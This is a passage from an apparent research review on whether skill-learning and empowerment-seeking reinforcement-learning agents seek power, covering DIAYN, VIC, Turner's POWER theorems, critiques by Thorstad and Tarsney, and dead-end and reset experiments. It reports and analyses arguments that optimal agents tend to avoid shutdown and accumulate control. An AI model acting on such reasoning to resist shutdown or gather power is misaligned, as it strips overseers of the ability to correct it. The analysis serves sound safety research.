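The argument from a fixed start applies more to some methods than to others. Variational Intrinsic Control, which Gregor and colleagues published before DIAYN, maximizes the information between a skill and the state where it ends, given the state where it began. In the training loop that Božić and colleagues describe, the agent picks a skill with probabilities that depend on its current state and follows that skill until it ends. The discriminator then sees the first and last states and guesses the skill. The next skill starts where the previous one ended, whereas DIAYN runs a single skill for the whole episode.

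The agent thus learns what it can do from each state it reaches, and its average reward from a state estimates that state's empowerment, which a power-seeker would need to know. Gregor and colleagues suggest giving this estimate to an empowerment-maximizing agent. They think such an agent should aim for states where it will have the most control after further learning, rather than states where it already has the most.

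The estimate of empowerment depends on whether skills can react to events. Gregor and colleagues built a grid with a narrow corridor leading to an open square, where a wrong step sent the agent to a corner that was hard to escape. Moves sometimes failed at random, so an agent following a fixed sequence of actions soon lost track of its position and made a wrong step. The older measure of empowerment assumes fixed sequences and is highest in the corridor. The newer measure is highest in the square, because it lets the agent observe its position and so cross safely. An empowerment maximizer would head for the corridor or the square depending on which measure its designer used. Gregor and colleagues also developed a second version of their method that treats the actions themselves as the skills. *Variational Intrinsic Control Revisited* (2020) identifies a bias that keeps this version from reaching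 maximal empowerment in environments with randomness.

Božić and colleagues argue that switching skills within an episode gives an agent a built-in incentive to avoid getting stuck. Once the half-cheetah is helpless on its back, every later skill ends in much the same way and earns little. But these low rewards discourage the skill that caused the fall only if the training algorithm counts them as part of that skill's return. In the loop that Božić and colleagues write out, each skill learns from its own reward, so the skill that caused the fall would have no reason to change. If a designer did pass later rewards back to earlier skills, each skill would gain from ending in a good place to start the next one. The objective would then reward the agent for accumulating control as well as for using it.

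Newer methods also learn skills from many start states. *Latent-Predictive Empowerment* (2024) defines a state's empowerment as the size of the largest set of distinct skills available there, and notes that this number can serve as a reward for decision-making. *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2026) describes training skills on recorded experience by adjusting what each skill does in a given state so that different skills lead to futures that are easier to tell apart. Empowerment scores affect where the agent goes only if some policy receives them as its reward.

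Removing resets would not necessarily lead a skill learner to keep its options open either. In an appendix to *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji and colleagues consider an agent that draws a new skill each time the last one halts, in one unbroken run, and measure how much the first skill affects the agent's later location. In the example of the hub and four rooms, if the doors stay open, later skills soon move the agent elsewhere and the effect of the first choice fades. If the doors lock behind the agent, its location reveals the first choice for the rest of the run, so by this measure the first skill has more influence when it cannot be undone.

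## The view that power-seeking arrives with later rewards

According to the third view, an agent's incentive to seek power begins when a later task introduces an ordinary reward, because pretraining gives the agent no goal that survival and resources could serve. An agent that does not build up control while learning its skills may therefore start to do so afterwards. The skills matter mainly because they make the agent better at pursuing whatever the later reward favours.

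The main support for this view comes from theorems about agents that maximize reward. These agents are not rewarded for having options, but they tend to move towards states with more options because doing so is optimal for more of the reward functions they might be given.

### POWER

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They represent a goal by a reward function R, which gives every state a number. The optimal value V\*(s) is the most discounted reward that an agent with that goal can collect from state s. POWER averages this over a distribution of reward functions:

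POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V\*(s) − R(s)]

Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the starting state, which the agent can no longer affect. The factor in front turns the discounted total into an average per step, so POWER is on the same scale as the rewards.

Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. In a dead end the agent gets the same reward forever, so POWER is 1/2. If the agent can move at once to any of n states and stay there, it picks the best one. The chance that all n rewards fall below x is xⁿ, so the expected best reward is 1 minus the integral of xⁿ from 0 to 1, which is n/(n + 1). POWER is therefore 2/3 for two states, 3/4 for three and 5/6 for five.

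The hub in the previous section has five places to stay, counting the hub itself, so its POWER is 5/6. If the doors lock behind the agent, each room's POWER is 1/2. If they stay open, each room's POWER approaches 5/6 as γ approaches 1.

Extra options add less and less to POWER. Going from ten options to twenty raises it only from 0.91 to 0.95, while empowerment rises by one bit. How quickly the gains shrink depends on the reward distribution. If only one state in a thousand had any value, ten options would give the agent about a 1% chance of reaching a valuable one, and a thousand options about 63%. Such an agent would have reason to keep gathering options for much longer.

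### What the theorems prove

POWER is an average over many goals, but an agent acts on one, so Turner and colleagues also ask how many reward functions make a given action optimal.

An agent must choose between two doors. One leads to a closet with no way out, and the other leads to a suite of two rooms. The agent can stay in either room of the suite, and its goal is to maximize its long-run average reward. If the closet gives a reward of 3 and the rooms give 2 and 1, the agent should enter the closet. But these three rewards can be assigned to the three places in six ways, and the suite is the better choice in four of them.

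For any reward function that makes the closet best, swapping the closet's reward with the first room's makes the first room best, so the agent should enter the suite. Two different reward functions remain different after the swap, so the reward functions that favour the closet cannot outnumber those that favour the suite.

The general theorem has the same structure. It applies when the options that follow one action contain a copy, under such a swap, of the options that follow another, and the agent can reach each set only by taking the corresponding action. Then, for any reward function, at least as many of its permutations favour the action with more options as favour the other.

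If later rewards count for less, the copy must match entire paths, including their timing, and few environments are that symmetric. The theorem applies much more widely if the agent maximizes its long-run average reward, because then only the states where it ends up matter. In the video game Pac-Man, a collision with a ghost ends the game in a single frozen state, while staying alive gives access to thousands of other endings. Most reward functions on this game therefore favour staying alive, even though most are unrelated to the score. Turner and colleagues similarly conclude that if people can shut an agent down, most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown.

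This behaviour differs from that of an agent rewarded for potential empowerment. If the fork offers the closet or the hub with its four rooms, and the six places have independent uniform rewards, the closet is the best place one time in six. The agent goes to the hub the other five times, but in four of those five cases it then leaves for a room and stays there. It would need a reason to delay its choice and wait at the hub, such as not yet knowing its goal. Turner's (2022) dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, models this situation as a game in which a person tells the agent its objective only after it has begun to act. A skill learner is not in that situation, because its reward does not depend on later tasks.

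More POWER does not always make an action more likely to be optimal, either. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, going north gives access to three final states, and going northeast gives access to two of the same three. With uniformly distributed rewards and γ close to 1, POWER is 3/4 to the north and 2/3 to the northeast. Yet north is optimal for only a third of reward functions, because for the rest, going northeast is a shorter route to the best final state.

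### Agents that make mistakes

These theorems assume that the agent finds the best policy, which real agents rarely do. In his dissertation, Turner extends them to "retargetable" decision procedures, a result he also published with Prasad Tadepalli in 2022. A procedure is retargetable if changing its settings, such as the reward function, can redirect it to a different outcome. Suppose an agent at the fork picks its best place 70% of the time and otherwise picks one of the three places at random. Under four of the six permutations it ends up in the suite 90% of the time, and under the other two, 20% of the time. Despite its mistakes, the agent still usually ends up in the suite under most permutations. Turner also shows that the proportion of settings that lead to power-seeking grows with the amount of power at stake.

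Krakovna and Kramar built on the same model in a 2023 paper, *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, and reached the conclusion in its title. Trained agents are a harder case because training makes some goals much more likely than others, which a simple count of permutations doesn't account for.

Turner and colleagues also adapt POWER to agents with limited knowledge, by averaging the return of the best policy the agent knows rather than the best that exists. You don't have the power to win the lottery just because some policy would have you buy the winning ticket. In their example, an agent can go left, where two final states are easy to reach, or right, where there are three, but two of those each require one exact action out of an astronomically large number. With full knowledge, going right has a POWER of 3/4 and going left has 2/3. If the agent has never found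 the rare actions, going right has a POWER of only 1/2, so the agent gains more power by going left.

Pretraining can therefore increase an agent's power even if the agent stays in the same state. If rewards in this example are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the agent's power in the starting state is 1/2 when it acts at random, 3/4 when it can reliably reach three of the five final states, and 5/6 when it can reliably reach all five.

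### Where POWER and empowerment disagree

In an appendix, Turner and colleagues argue that POWER captures control over the future better than empowerment does. Empowerment in its original form is measured a fixed number of steps ahead, and its value can depend on that number. Suppose an agent can step from a hall into either of two rooms, but must return to the hall on the next step. Its empowerment in the hall is 1 bit one step ahead and 0 bits two steps ahead, and it keeps alternating as the horizon grows. With uniform rewards, POWER instead converges to 7/12, or about 0.58, as γ approaches 1, because the agent spends half its time in the better room.

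Their other example concerns combinations of choices. An agent passes through one of two corridors and then stays in one of two rooms. In one building each corridor leads only to its own room, while in a second building both corridors lead to both rooms. Empowerment is 1 bit in both buildings, whether measured over the corridors or the rooms. But an agent that favours the left corridor and the right room may be able to have both only in the second building. If rewards are independent and identically distributed, POWER is higher in the second building whenever γ is between 0 and 1.

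Turner and colleagues acknowledge that a modified version of empowerment might handle these cases. Ji and colleagues' version, which uses skills and a random halting time, handles only the first case. It gives the hall a single value, about 0.49 bits with γ at 0.95. In the corridor example, it gives both buildings 0.95 bits, because the state at the halt shows either a corridor or a room, never the combination of the two. An agent rewarded for potential empowerment would be indifferent between the two buildings' entrances, whereas many agents with a task would prefer the second.

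### Does empowerment prepare an agent for later rewards?

Empowerment could still be a useful guide to how well an agent will do when it is later given a task. Salge, Glackin and Polani proposed that empowerment motivates behaviour that helps with many goals. Ji and colleagues prove a limited version of this in *The Geometry of Empowerment*.

In their setting, an agent has learned skills from a start state s₀, and a reward function then arrives at random. Each state's reward is independent and normally distributed around zero, with the same variance everywhere, so the distribution is isotropic, meaning that it favours no direction. The agent chooses the skill with the highest average reward. If J is the average result of that choice, their Theorem 4.3 states that

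J(s₀) ≥ I(Z; S₊ | S₀ = s₀) / (c√(2π)), with c ≈ 0.8

The information is measured in natural units, and the bound is about a third of a unit of reward per bit. J is closely related to POWER, since both average the best available return over many reward functions, but J is restricted to the skills the agent has learned.

The proof has two steps. First, the best skill does at least as well as any particular skill, and at least as well as the repertoire's average. The agent must therefore gain from choosing whenever a skill's state occupancy differs from the average occupancy, and it gains more when the difference is larger. Second, a repertoire can transmit a lot of information only if its skills differ from the average in this way.

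The guarantee is loose, since the hub's best repertoire transmits about 2.1 bits, which guarantees a J of about 0.7, but the actual value is about 2.5. The theorem also doesn't imply that a start with more empowerment is better for later tasks. Suppose one start lets an agent reach either of two rooms reliably. Another offers three rooms, but the agent reaches the one it aims for 85% of the time and otherwise ends up in one of the other two at random. The first start has more potential empowerment, at 1 bit compared with about 0.83. But the agent's average return, in standard deviations of the reward, is higher from the second start, at about 0.66 compared with 0.56. POWER with uniform rewards is also higher for the second start, at 0.69 compared with 0.67.

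In continuous spaces the link can fail completely. In Ji and colleagues' Proposition G.2, any number of distinguishable destinations lie inside a ball of radius ε. If the reward changes by at most one unit per unit of distance, the returns of any two skills differ by at most 2γε. With γ at 0.95, skills that lead to 1,024 spots within a centimetre of a given point would transmit 9.5 bits, but if the reward changed by at most one unit per metre, choosing among them could gain the agent no more than 0.019. The half-cheetah's fixed poses are likewise of little use to an agent that must later run.

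The theorem also requires rewards that treat all states alike. In an appendix, Ji and colleagues show that the guarantee weakens, and can vanish, when some directions of reward vary less than others. For any number of skills, they construct an environment and a distribution of rewards where the skills transmit a lot of information but J is zero. For example, this happens if each skill leads to its own room and every later task values all the rooms equally. Real tasks are rarely spread evenly over all possible reward functions, so a designer cannot assume that a highly empowered agent is ready for the tasks people will give it.

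### From useful to pursued

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) continues a critique of the theorems that Thorstad began in 2024. He points out that Bostrom's thesis moves from the claim that power would help with many goals to the claim that many agents will pursue it. Money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. The argument for catastrophe needs an even stronger claim, that many agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

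He argues that the theorems do not establish this. POWER measures how well placed an agent is to achieve its goals, and an agent could want to be well placed to save whales. Avoiding shutdown is also different from taking control of people. Turner and colleagues only conjectured that far-sighted agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others, and they wrote that they did not yet formally understand when seeking POWER leads an agent to disempower others.

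Thorstad's most basic objection is to counting permutations, because an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them. In his example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but that doesn't show he could easily have become one. Adding more crimes to the list would add more permutations that favour crime without making him any more likely to commit one. Turner and colleagues accept part of this, noting that some permutations may be more likely than others in practice and that designers try to specify good rewards.

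Thorstad makes a related point with a thought experiment that replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most permutations favour entering it. If agents would enter, people could use Dreamland to contain them. If they would not, because all its states are much alike to them, then the number of states is a poor guide to behaviour, and the argument about shutdown loses its force too. The theorem remains true, but it has little predictive value unless the states counted differ in ways that are likely to matter to the agent's goals.

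A defender of the third view can reply that training sometimes leads agents to value resources. Thorstad himself cites an agent that learned to open chests with keys and came to value the keys as well. In places with many keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Turner describes a more dangerous version, in which agents trained on a wide range of tasks come to value survival and resources because these helped with the tasks. In both cases, training with a task reward makes the agent treat a means as a goal, which it may keep pursuing after it stops being useful.

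Thorstad responds that such examples depend on very simple systems, and that language models understand human morality too well to make these mistakes. He reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o refused to consider giving people tumours to speed up cancer research. But a model's answer to a question is weak evidence of what it would do. His response also does little to address the skill learners described so far, which have no training in human morality.

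### How much the thesis predicts

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in the idea that agents tend to seek power. He reads Thorstad's 2024 paper as showing that the idea lacks support rather than refuting it, and tries to supply more general support. The earlier theorems assume that an agent maximizes a discounted sum of rewards, which suits reinforcement learning. Tarsney instead uses a finite tree of choices and chance events in which the agent cares only about the final outcome.

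In his framework, a position gives an agent power through the lotteries it makes available, where a lottery assigns a probability to each outcome. He assumes nobody knows the agent's goals, so any assignment of values to outcomes is as likely as the same assignment with two outcomes' values swapped. If one position offers every lottery another does and some more, the agent is more likely to choose it. If the position extends the available lotteries in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, the agent is almost certain to choose it and will accept at least a small risk of a bad outcome to get there. Survival usually fits this pattern, because an agent that survives can still do nothing, and so keeps roughly the lottery that its destruction would have produced.

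Most real choices open some options and close others, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what an agent with unknown goals will choose. For example, suppose there are ten possible outcomes and two positions. The first position lets the agent exclude any one outcome and makes the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/4, with 1/12 for each of the rest. An agent that values nine outcomes at 1 and one at 0 prefers the first position, where it expects 1 rather than 11/12. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0 prefers the second, where it expects 1/4 rather than 1/9. POWER ranks the two positions only after someone has chosen a distribution of reward functions. With uniform rewards, the second position has slightly higher POWER, at 0.57 compared with 0.55.

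The prediction is much stronger for an agent that could gain absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position is better for any goal, and near-absolute power is nearly as good. In a world with many powerful actors, where seeking power is risky and uses resources, Tarsney thinks the thesis may have little predictive value. He adds that an agent can gain power without taking it from others. For example, if everyone in a group would accept whatever pizza topping anyone else suggested, they would all have absolute power over the pizza. But when people want different things and will not defer to one another, power becomes at least partly rivalrous.

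### When options are the reward

Several of these objections no longer apply if an agent's reward is its own potential empowerment. Thorstad's step from "useful" to "pursued" is unnecessary because having options is the agent's goal. The agent also has no concern for fairness or welfare to restrain it unless a designer adds one. Permutations don't matter either, because the agent's reward function is known.

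The lack of a complete ranking doesn't stop the agent from choosing either, because empowerment assigns a number to every state and the agent chooses the state with the higher value. In Tarsney's example, it would choose the position that excludes an outcome, which has about 0.15 bits of empowerment, compared with 0.13 for the other. Uniform POWER is higher in the other position, so maximising empowerment can lead the agent away from the position that would best prepare it for an unknown task.

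Dreamland, however, is a bigger problem for the claim that such an agent is dangerous. If the agent's measure of empowerment treats the states of a large Dreamland as distinct, the agent has a strong reason to enter and stay.

All of the objections still apply to a skill learner. If it were later given a task reward, the theorems would apply to it, with all their limits. Before then, if the discriminator receives only the final location, a skill learner trained at the fork does best with three equally likely skills, one for the closet and one for each of the suite's two rooms. Two thirds of its episodes would end in the suite, which matches the proportion of permutations that favour the suite. The other third would end in the closet, which the agent cannot leave.

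## Do these agents avoid irreversible states?

At the fork, a skill learner with resets ends a third of its episodes in a closet it cannot leave. A slightly larger hypothetical example shows when such an agent treats a dead end like any other destination, and what would make it avoid one.

In the start state, the agent has two actions. One leads to a dead end, D, where no action has any effect. The other leads to a hub, from which the agent must move to room A, B or C. In a room, it can stay or go back to the hub. Every move succeeds. A skill lasts two steps, and then a reset returns the agent to the start state.

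### A dead end as one more outcome

Suppose first that the discriminator sees only the state where a skill ends. Two steps after the start, the agent can be in the dead end D or in A, B or C. The best repertoire reaches each with probability 1/4 and transmits 2 bits. A repertoire that left out D would transmit log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, so the learner gains 0.42 bits by entering D. A perfect learner goes to D as often as to room A, even though it can leave A but not D, because the two are equally easy to recognise.

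How often the learner ends up in dead ends depends on how many of them it can tell apart. If the agent could break down in three ways that it could tell apart, half of its skills would end in a breakdown. If D looked exactly like room A, the two would share a probability of 1/3, and every way of splitting it between them would score equally well on the learner's objective.

DIAYN's discriminator sees every state along the way, and this makes D more attractive. Let the discriminator see the agent at one of the two steps, each equally likely. A skill for D is in D both times. A skill for room A is at the hub after the first step, where nobody could tell it from a skill for B or C. If p is the probability of drawing the skill for D, and the other three skills share the rest equally, the repertoire transmits

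h(p) + (1 − p) × ½ log₂ 3

bits, where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). The first term is the information about whether the agent went to D. The second is the information about which room it chose, which only half of the observations reveal. The sum is largest when (1 − p)/p = √3, so p is 1/(1 + √3), or about 37%, and the repertoire transmits about 1.45 bits. Each room gets about 21%. These frequencies also put all four skills equally far from the average occupancy, as Lemma 6.2 of Eysenbach and colleagues requires.

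D gets the largest share because the path to it doesn't overlap with any other path, not because D has no exit. If the agent could reach D only through the hub, the way it reaches the rooms, each of the four skills would go back to a share of 1/4.

Longer skills do not help much either. If each skill ran for a very long time, travel time would stop mattering, and the repertoire would gain skills that shuttle between the hub and a room. D's share would settle at about 24%. An agent that sits in D for a thousand steps is recognisable at every step, so it keeps collecting reward.

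An agent rewarded for potential empowerment instead goes to the hub every time. If it starts in the hub or any of the three rooms, it can be in any of those four places after two steps, so its potential empowerment is 2 bits. In D it is 0 bits. With γ at 0.95, the agent can expect a total reward of about 40 from going to the hub and 0 from going to D.

*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025) extends this reasoning to states that are hard, but not impossible, to leave. It measures irreversibility by the time and energy needed to undo a change, so taking the lid off a glass jar is easy to reverse and smashing the jar is not. Death is the limiting case. The paper argues that an agent seeking empowerment should avoid any course that is likely to narrow its later options, even if it doesn't lead to a dead end. This argument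 is conceptual and has no experimental support, but it follows from the definition of empowerment as long as the agent looks far enough ahead. For a skill learner with resets, however, it makes no difference whether D takes a minute, a year or forever to leave if the skill ends there.

As at the fork, the skill learner's frequencies match those for independent random rewards. D is the best of the four end states for 1/4 of reward functions, and one of the rooms is best for the other 3/4. But an agent with one of these reward functions either always goes to D or never does, and most never do, whereas a skill learner goes to D in a quarter of its episodes, whatever task it is later meant to do.

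### Accidents

A skill learner may still look cautious if it can enter a dead end by accident. Suppose the agent slips on its way to a room one time in ten and lands in D. The best repertoire then transmits about 1.63 bits instead of 2, because the discriminator can't tell whether an agent in D was following the skill for reaching D or slipped. The learner could recover the other 0.37 bits by learning not to slip. An observer who saw it keep away from places where it might slip into D might conclude that it was trying to avoid D altogether.

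But the calculation would be the same if a slip put the agent in an ordinary fourth room with an open door. Accidents lower the reward because they make the skills harder to tell apart. The learner would still have one skill that deliberately entered D.

Gregor and colleagues came closest to testing this with their grid that had the hard-to-escape corner. Their agent learned skills that took it across the grid to many different places, so it had learned not to fall into the corner by mistake.

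That result doesn't show that the agent avoided the corner because it was hard to leave, since a skill that kept falling into the corner would be hard to recognise even if the corner were easy to leave. Gregor and colleagues also don't report how often a skill ended there. By the reasoning above, one skill that deliberately went to the corner would be useful in a good repertoire, because the corner is easy to reach and identify.

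### What resets hide

So far a reset has followed every skill, and the agent has never had to live with the results of entering D. Now remove the resets and let K further skills follow, each starting where the last one ended. From the hub or any room, the next skill can transmit 2 bits. From D it transmits nothing. Suppose also that the training algorithm credits the first choice with everything that the later skills transmit. Scored on end states, the total is

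h(p) + (1 − p)(log₂ 3 + 2K)

The slope of h(p) is log₂[(1 − p)/p], so the total is largest when

log₂[(1 − p)/p] = log₂ 3 + 2K

Raising 2 to the power of each side gives (1 − p)/p = 3 × 4ᴷ, and therefore

p = 1/(1 + 3 × 4ᴷ)

When K = 0, the probability of entering D is 1/4, as before. It falls to 1/13 with one further skill and 1/49 with two. With ten, the agent would enter D about once in 3.1 million runs.

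The formula is easier to understand as a count of possible histories. Entering D leaves exactly one, in which nothing else happens. Each of the three rooms can be followed by four outcomes of the next skill, four of the one after that, and so on, so the rooms lead to 3 × 4ᴷ histories in all. The learner does best by making every history equally likely, so it should enter D only as often as it produces any single history that begins in a room. Entering D always keeps some value because it remains a distinct outcome.

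A method that fixes the probabilities of its skills, as DIAYN does, cannot make a skill rare in this way. With four equally likely skills for the first choice, the learner can use one to reach D, which yields 2 + 1.5K bits in total, or leave D out and send two skills to the same room, which yields 1.5 + 2K bits. The two plans tie at K = 1, and leaving D out yields more from K = 2 onwards.

These results depend on much more than the absence of resets. In the example, the agent passes the entrance to D only once. Suppose instead that every skill offers the same choice between D and three rooms. A run of two skills again has 13 histories. The agent enters D with its first skill in one of them, enters D with its second skill in three, and never enters D in nine. The chance of entering D on the first skill falls to 1/13, but an agent that is still free at the last skill enters D a quarter of the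 time, because nothing follows. As the run gets longer, the total chance of ending in D approaches 1/3, and two thirds of those entries come on the last skill. So a learner whose run has a known end postpones entering the dead end. If the run has no end, and each later skill counts for 5% less than the one before, the chance of entering D falls to about one in 3.5 billion per skill.

Whether a skill gets credit for the rewards of later skills matters just as much. In the training loop that Božić and colleagues describe, each skill learns only from its own reward. The skill that enters D would therefore keep its full score, and the probability of entering D would stay at 1/4 with or without resets. Without resets, an agent that could reach D every time would have about a 6% chance of still being free after ten skills, and it would eventually get stuck.

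Removing the resets can even make the agent prefer D more strongly. This happens under the measure that Ji and colleagues apply to an unbroken run, which counts only the first skill's effect on the agent's later location. In the original version of the example, the only lasting difference is whether the agent is in D, so the first skill transmits the most information, 1 bit, if it takes the agent into D half the time.

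Whether these agents avoid irreversible states therefore depends largely, but not only, on resets. If the environment resets after every skill, the learner gains nothing from being able to leave D. If there are no resets and later skills count in full, it has nearly the same reason to avoid D as an agent rewarded for potential empowerment. Christov-Moore and colleagues make a similar distinction. They note that in ordinary training a terminal state is just a transition that triggers a reset, and they call an agent "mortal" only if there are states from which no outside reset will rescue it. A standard skill learner is not mortal by this definition, so we should not expect it to behave like a mortal agent.

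### Staying alive for the sake of the reward

In the example, the episode continues while the agent is in D. Many simulators instead end the episode when the agent fails, which can create a different kind of survival incentive that depends on the sign of the reward.

DIAYN's reward is log q(z|s) − log p(z). Suppose there are 50 equally likely skills and the discriminator gives the right one a probability of 0.5. Using natural logarithms, log q(z|s) is about −0.7 and −log p(z) is about +3.9, so the agent receives about +3.2 per step. It therefore gets far more reward by staying up for a 1,000-step episode (about 3,200) than by falling over and ending the episode after ten steps (about 32).

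Removing the log p(z) term gives the agent an incentive to fall over and end the episode as soon as it can, even though the term is the same for every state and skill and the discriminator's predictions haven't changed. Without the term, the reward is about −0.7 a step, so a full episode totals about −700, while one that ends after ten steps totals only −7.

Eysenbach and colleagues explain in an appendix that the term keeps the reward from going below zero as long as the discriminator does better than chance. This encourages the agent to stay alive. Without the term, they write, an optimal agent would end the episode as soon as possible. They suggest dropping it in tasks where the designer wants the agent to finish quickly, such as mountain car, in which a car with a weak engine has to get up a hill.

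Adding a constant to the reward cannot change what an agent prefers when all episodes have the same length. The constant matters here only because the agent can affect when the episode ends. So this form of survival looks like a side effect of how rewards are summed, and a poor example of a drive for control.

A defender of the first view could answer that the constant is justified because it comes from the formula for mutual information and makes the reward zero when the agent's state gives no information about its skill. Eysenbach and colleagues make an argument of this sort. Suppose episodes never ended, but every skill eventually reached the same absorbing state, such as one where all the agent's sensors were broken. The discriminator could do no better than the prior there, so log q(z|s) would equal log p(z) and the reward would be zero from then on. Ending the episode and giving no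 further reward has the same effect. On this account, an agent that stays alive is avoiding a state in which it could no longer transmit information about its skill.

The argument holds only if all the skills end up in the same state, though. If only one skill breaks the agent, the discriminator will identify that skill from the broken state, and the skill would receive the full reward at every step until the episode ended. With four skills, that would be 2 bits per step, the most it could receive in any room. Such a death is unattractive because the simulator ends the episode there, so the incentive to survive would disappear if the simulation kept running.

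The incentive to keep the episode going can also fail early in training. With 50 skills, the reward is negative whenever the discriminator gives the correct skill less than a 2% chance, even with the log p(z) term. A skill that keeps reaching such states earns a higher total reward by ending the episode quickly, at least until the discriminator improves.

### What the experiments show

The reward favours survival, but it did not produce survival in every skill learned by the hopper, a one-legged robot whose episodes end when it falls. Eysenbach and colleagues trained the hopper with the log p(z) term in place, then scored its skills on the usual hopping task. Some skills stood or hopped for the entire episode, others hopped forward aggressively or dived backwards, and some fell over immediately. The skills that fell over immediately could have collected more reward by staying up in some recognisable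 way, so the training probably left them at a poor solution.

In Crafter, a survival game, Ji and colleagues' agents learned to dodge and kill enemies, but these agents had a separate policy rewarded for potential empowerment.

The best evidence on learning without resets comes from *Reset-Free Lifelong Learning with Skill-Space Planning* (Lu, Abbeel and colleagues, 2020). Lu and colleagues were concerned with what they call sink states, low-reward states that an agent struggles to escape, such as when a walking robot falls and can't get up. They trained hoppers with two standard reinforcement learning methods until the agents were nearly perfect at their task, then continued training without resets. All of the agents failed badly. Staying upright would have helped them earn their ordinary task reward, so an incentive to avoid a sink state evidently does not ensure that a learning agent avoids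 it.

In Lu and colleagues' own method, LiSP, the agent learns a set of skills with a mutual-information reward, and it learns a model of its environment. It plans by using the model to predict the results of various skill sequences and picking the one with the highest predicted task reward. On a hopper and a four-legged robot whose target speed changed from time to time, most LiSP runs stayed stable without resets.

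A second test used a grid with pits that a trapped agent could not leave on its own. The pits and goals moved every 100 steps, which freed any trapped agent, and Lu and colleagues counted how often the agent needed this rescue. LiSP easily avoided the pits, and so did the other methods that learned a model of the environment, including one that planned over single actions and had no skills. Lu and colleagues credit the use of a model. An agent that plans with one can foresee that a pit would keep it from its goals, which gives it an instrumental reason to avoid pits, as the third view would suggest.

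LiSP's training method also limits what it can show about the skill objective. The skills train mostly on simulated experience. The algorithm picks a state from the agent's memory, predicts a short stretch of experience from there, and then picks another state. Although the agent's actual environment never resets, each simulated run starts from a newly picked state, so a skill that led into a pit would not have to start its next run at the bottom.

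Other researchers explicitly train agents to return to their starting state. Resetting a video game takes no effort, but a physical robot often needs a person to put things back. *Continual Learning of Control Primitives* (2020) therefore trains a second policy to learn a varied set of skills for returning the robot to its initial state. A discriminator rewards the variety. The designers added the requirement to return separately, because they needed the robot to be ready for its next attempt.

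Designers who want an agent to avoid irreversible states altogether usually specify this explicitly. In *When to Ask for Help* (2022), an agent that enters an irreversible state forever receives a constant reward slightly below the lowest reward the task can give, so any action that leads there is worse than one that doesn't. A person resets the agent when it asks for help and labels which of its recent states were irreversible. Since an agent that has entered such a state stays in one, a binary search can find when it first did so, using about ten labels for a thousand steps. *Learning to Undo* (2025) replaces the human labels with a running estimate, from the agent's own experience, of whether it can get back within a set number of steps. It penalises actions that score badly on this estimate and can also return the agent to where it was.

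Rifel (2025), in *Empowerment-Guided Safety for Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, proposes using empowerment as the warning signal. The method would penalize the agent for moving into states with low empowerment, on the grounds that it is unlikely to recover from them. Rifel plans to test this on a pendulum and on a robot arm that must keep out of certain zones, and expects fewer safety violations but slower learning. The proposal reports no results yet. Because the method scores the states the agent moves to, even a success would be evidence about potential empowerment and not about skill learning.

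No known published experiment tests this question directly. Some benchmarks cover reset-free learning, and *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) treats reversibility as a variable. The fair test described at the outset has two equally recognisable destinations, only one of which has an exit. It would have to be run with a reset after every skill, then without resets, and also in a version where later rewards count towards earlier skills. The calculations above predict that the agent would visit both destinations equally in the first case and strongly prefer the one with an exit in the last. If an agent with resets still avoided the dead end, that would be evidence against the second view.

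## Do they gather resources and move to positions of influence?

A power-seeking agent should try to gain more options, as well as avoid dead ends that would remove the ones it has. Researchers have looked for attempts to gain options in agents whose reward is potential empowerment, first in small simulated worlds and recently in larger ones. They have much less evidence about ordinary skill learners.

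### Early experiments

Calculating empowerment exactly means going through every possible sequence of actions, so the first experiments used worlds with few states. In one of them, an agent moved to the centre of a maze, where it had the most mobility. *Changing the Environment based on Intrinsic Motivation* (2013) describes an agent that raised its empowerment by rearranging its world. When the experimenters considered replacing this agent, the gain remained for its successor, whereas a new agent in the maze would have to walk to the centre itself. They suggested that a group of such agents might restructure a world to their common benefit, as insects do when they build a hive. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014) documented the same kind of behaviour, also in a simple setting.

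*Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Mohamed and Rezende, 2015) made it possible to estimate empowerment from images. A neural network learns to infer which sequence of actions led from one state to another, which gives a lower bound on empowerment in the same way as DIAYN's discriminator. A second network learns to predict this estimate for each state, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm uses the prediction as a reward. Where empowerment could be calculated exactly, the agent's behaviour matched the exact result. Later researchers credit this work with an early demonstration of resource gathering, but only in simple environments.

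### How SEE works

*Scaling Empowered Agents*, by Ji and colleagues, introduces SEE ("Skills Estimate Empowerment"), designed for larger worlds. It trains two policies. The skill policy takes a code z, as in DIAYN, and learns to produce distinguishable results. The seeking policy takes no code and learns to reach states where the skills can produce many such results.

In each training episode, the seeking policy acts for the first 100 steps. The algorithm then records the current state, s₀, and draws a code at random, and the skill policy acts on that code until the episode ends. This skill phase lasts 300 steps in the robot environments and up to 900 in the survival game Crafter. Each skill starts wherever the seeking policy left the agent, so the skill policy trains in the places the seeking policy tends to reach.

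A classifier then learns to identify the skill from s₀ and a state the agent reached later. The skill policy's reward is, in principle,

log q(z|s₀, s′) − log p(z)

where s′ is the state after the agent's latest action. This is DIAYN's reward, except that the classifier also takes the skill's starting point into account. From these rewards the algorithm learns how much each skill can expect to earn from a given start. It averages this over eight randomly drawn skills to get an estimate of the start's potential empowerment. The seeking policy receives that estimate as its reward at every step.

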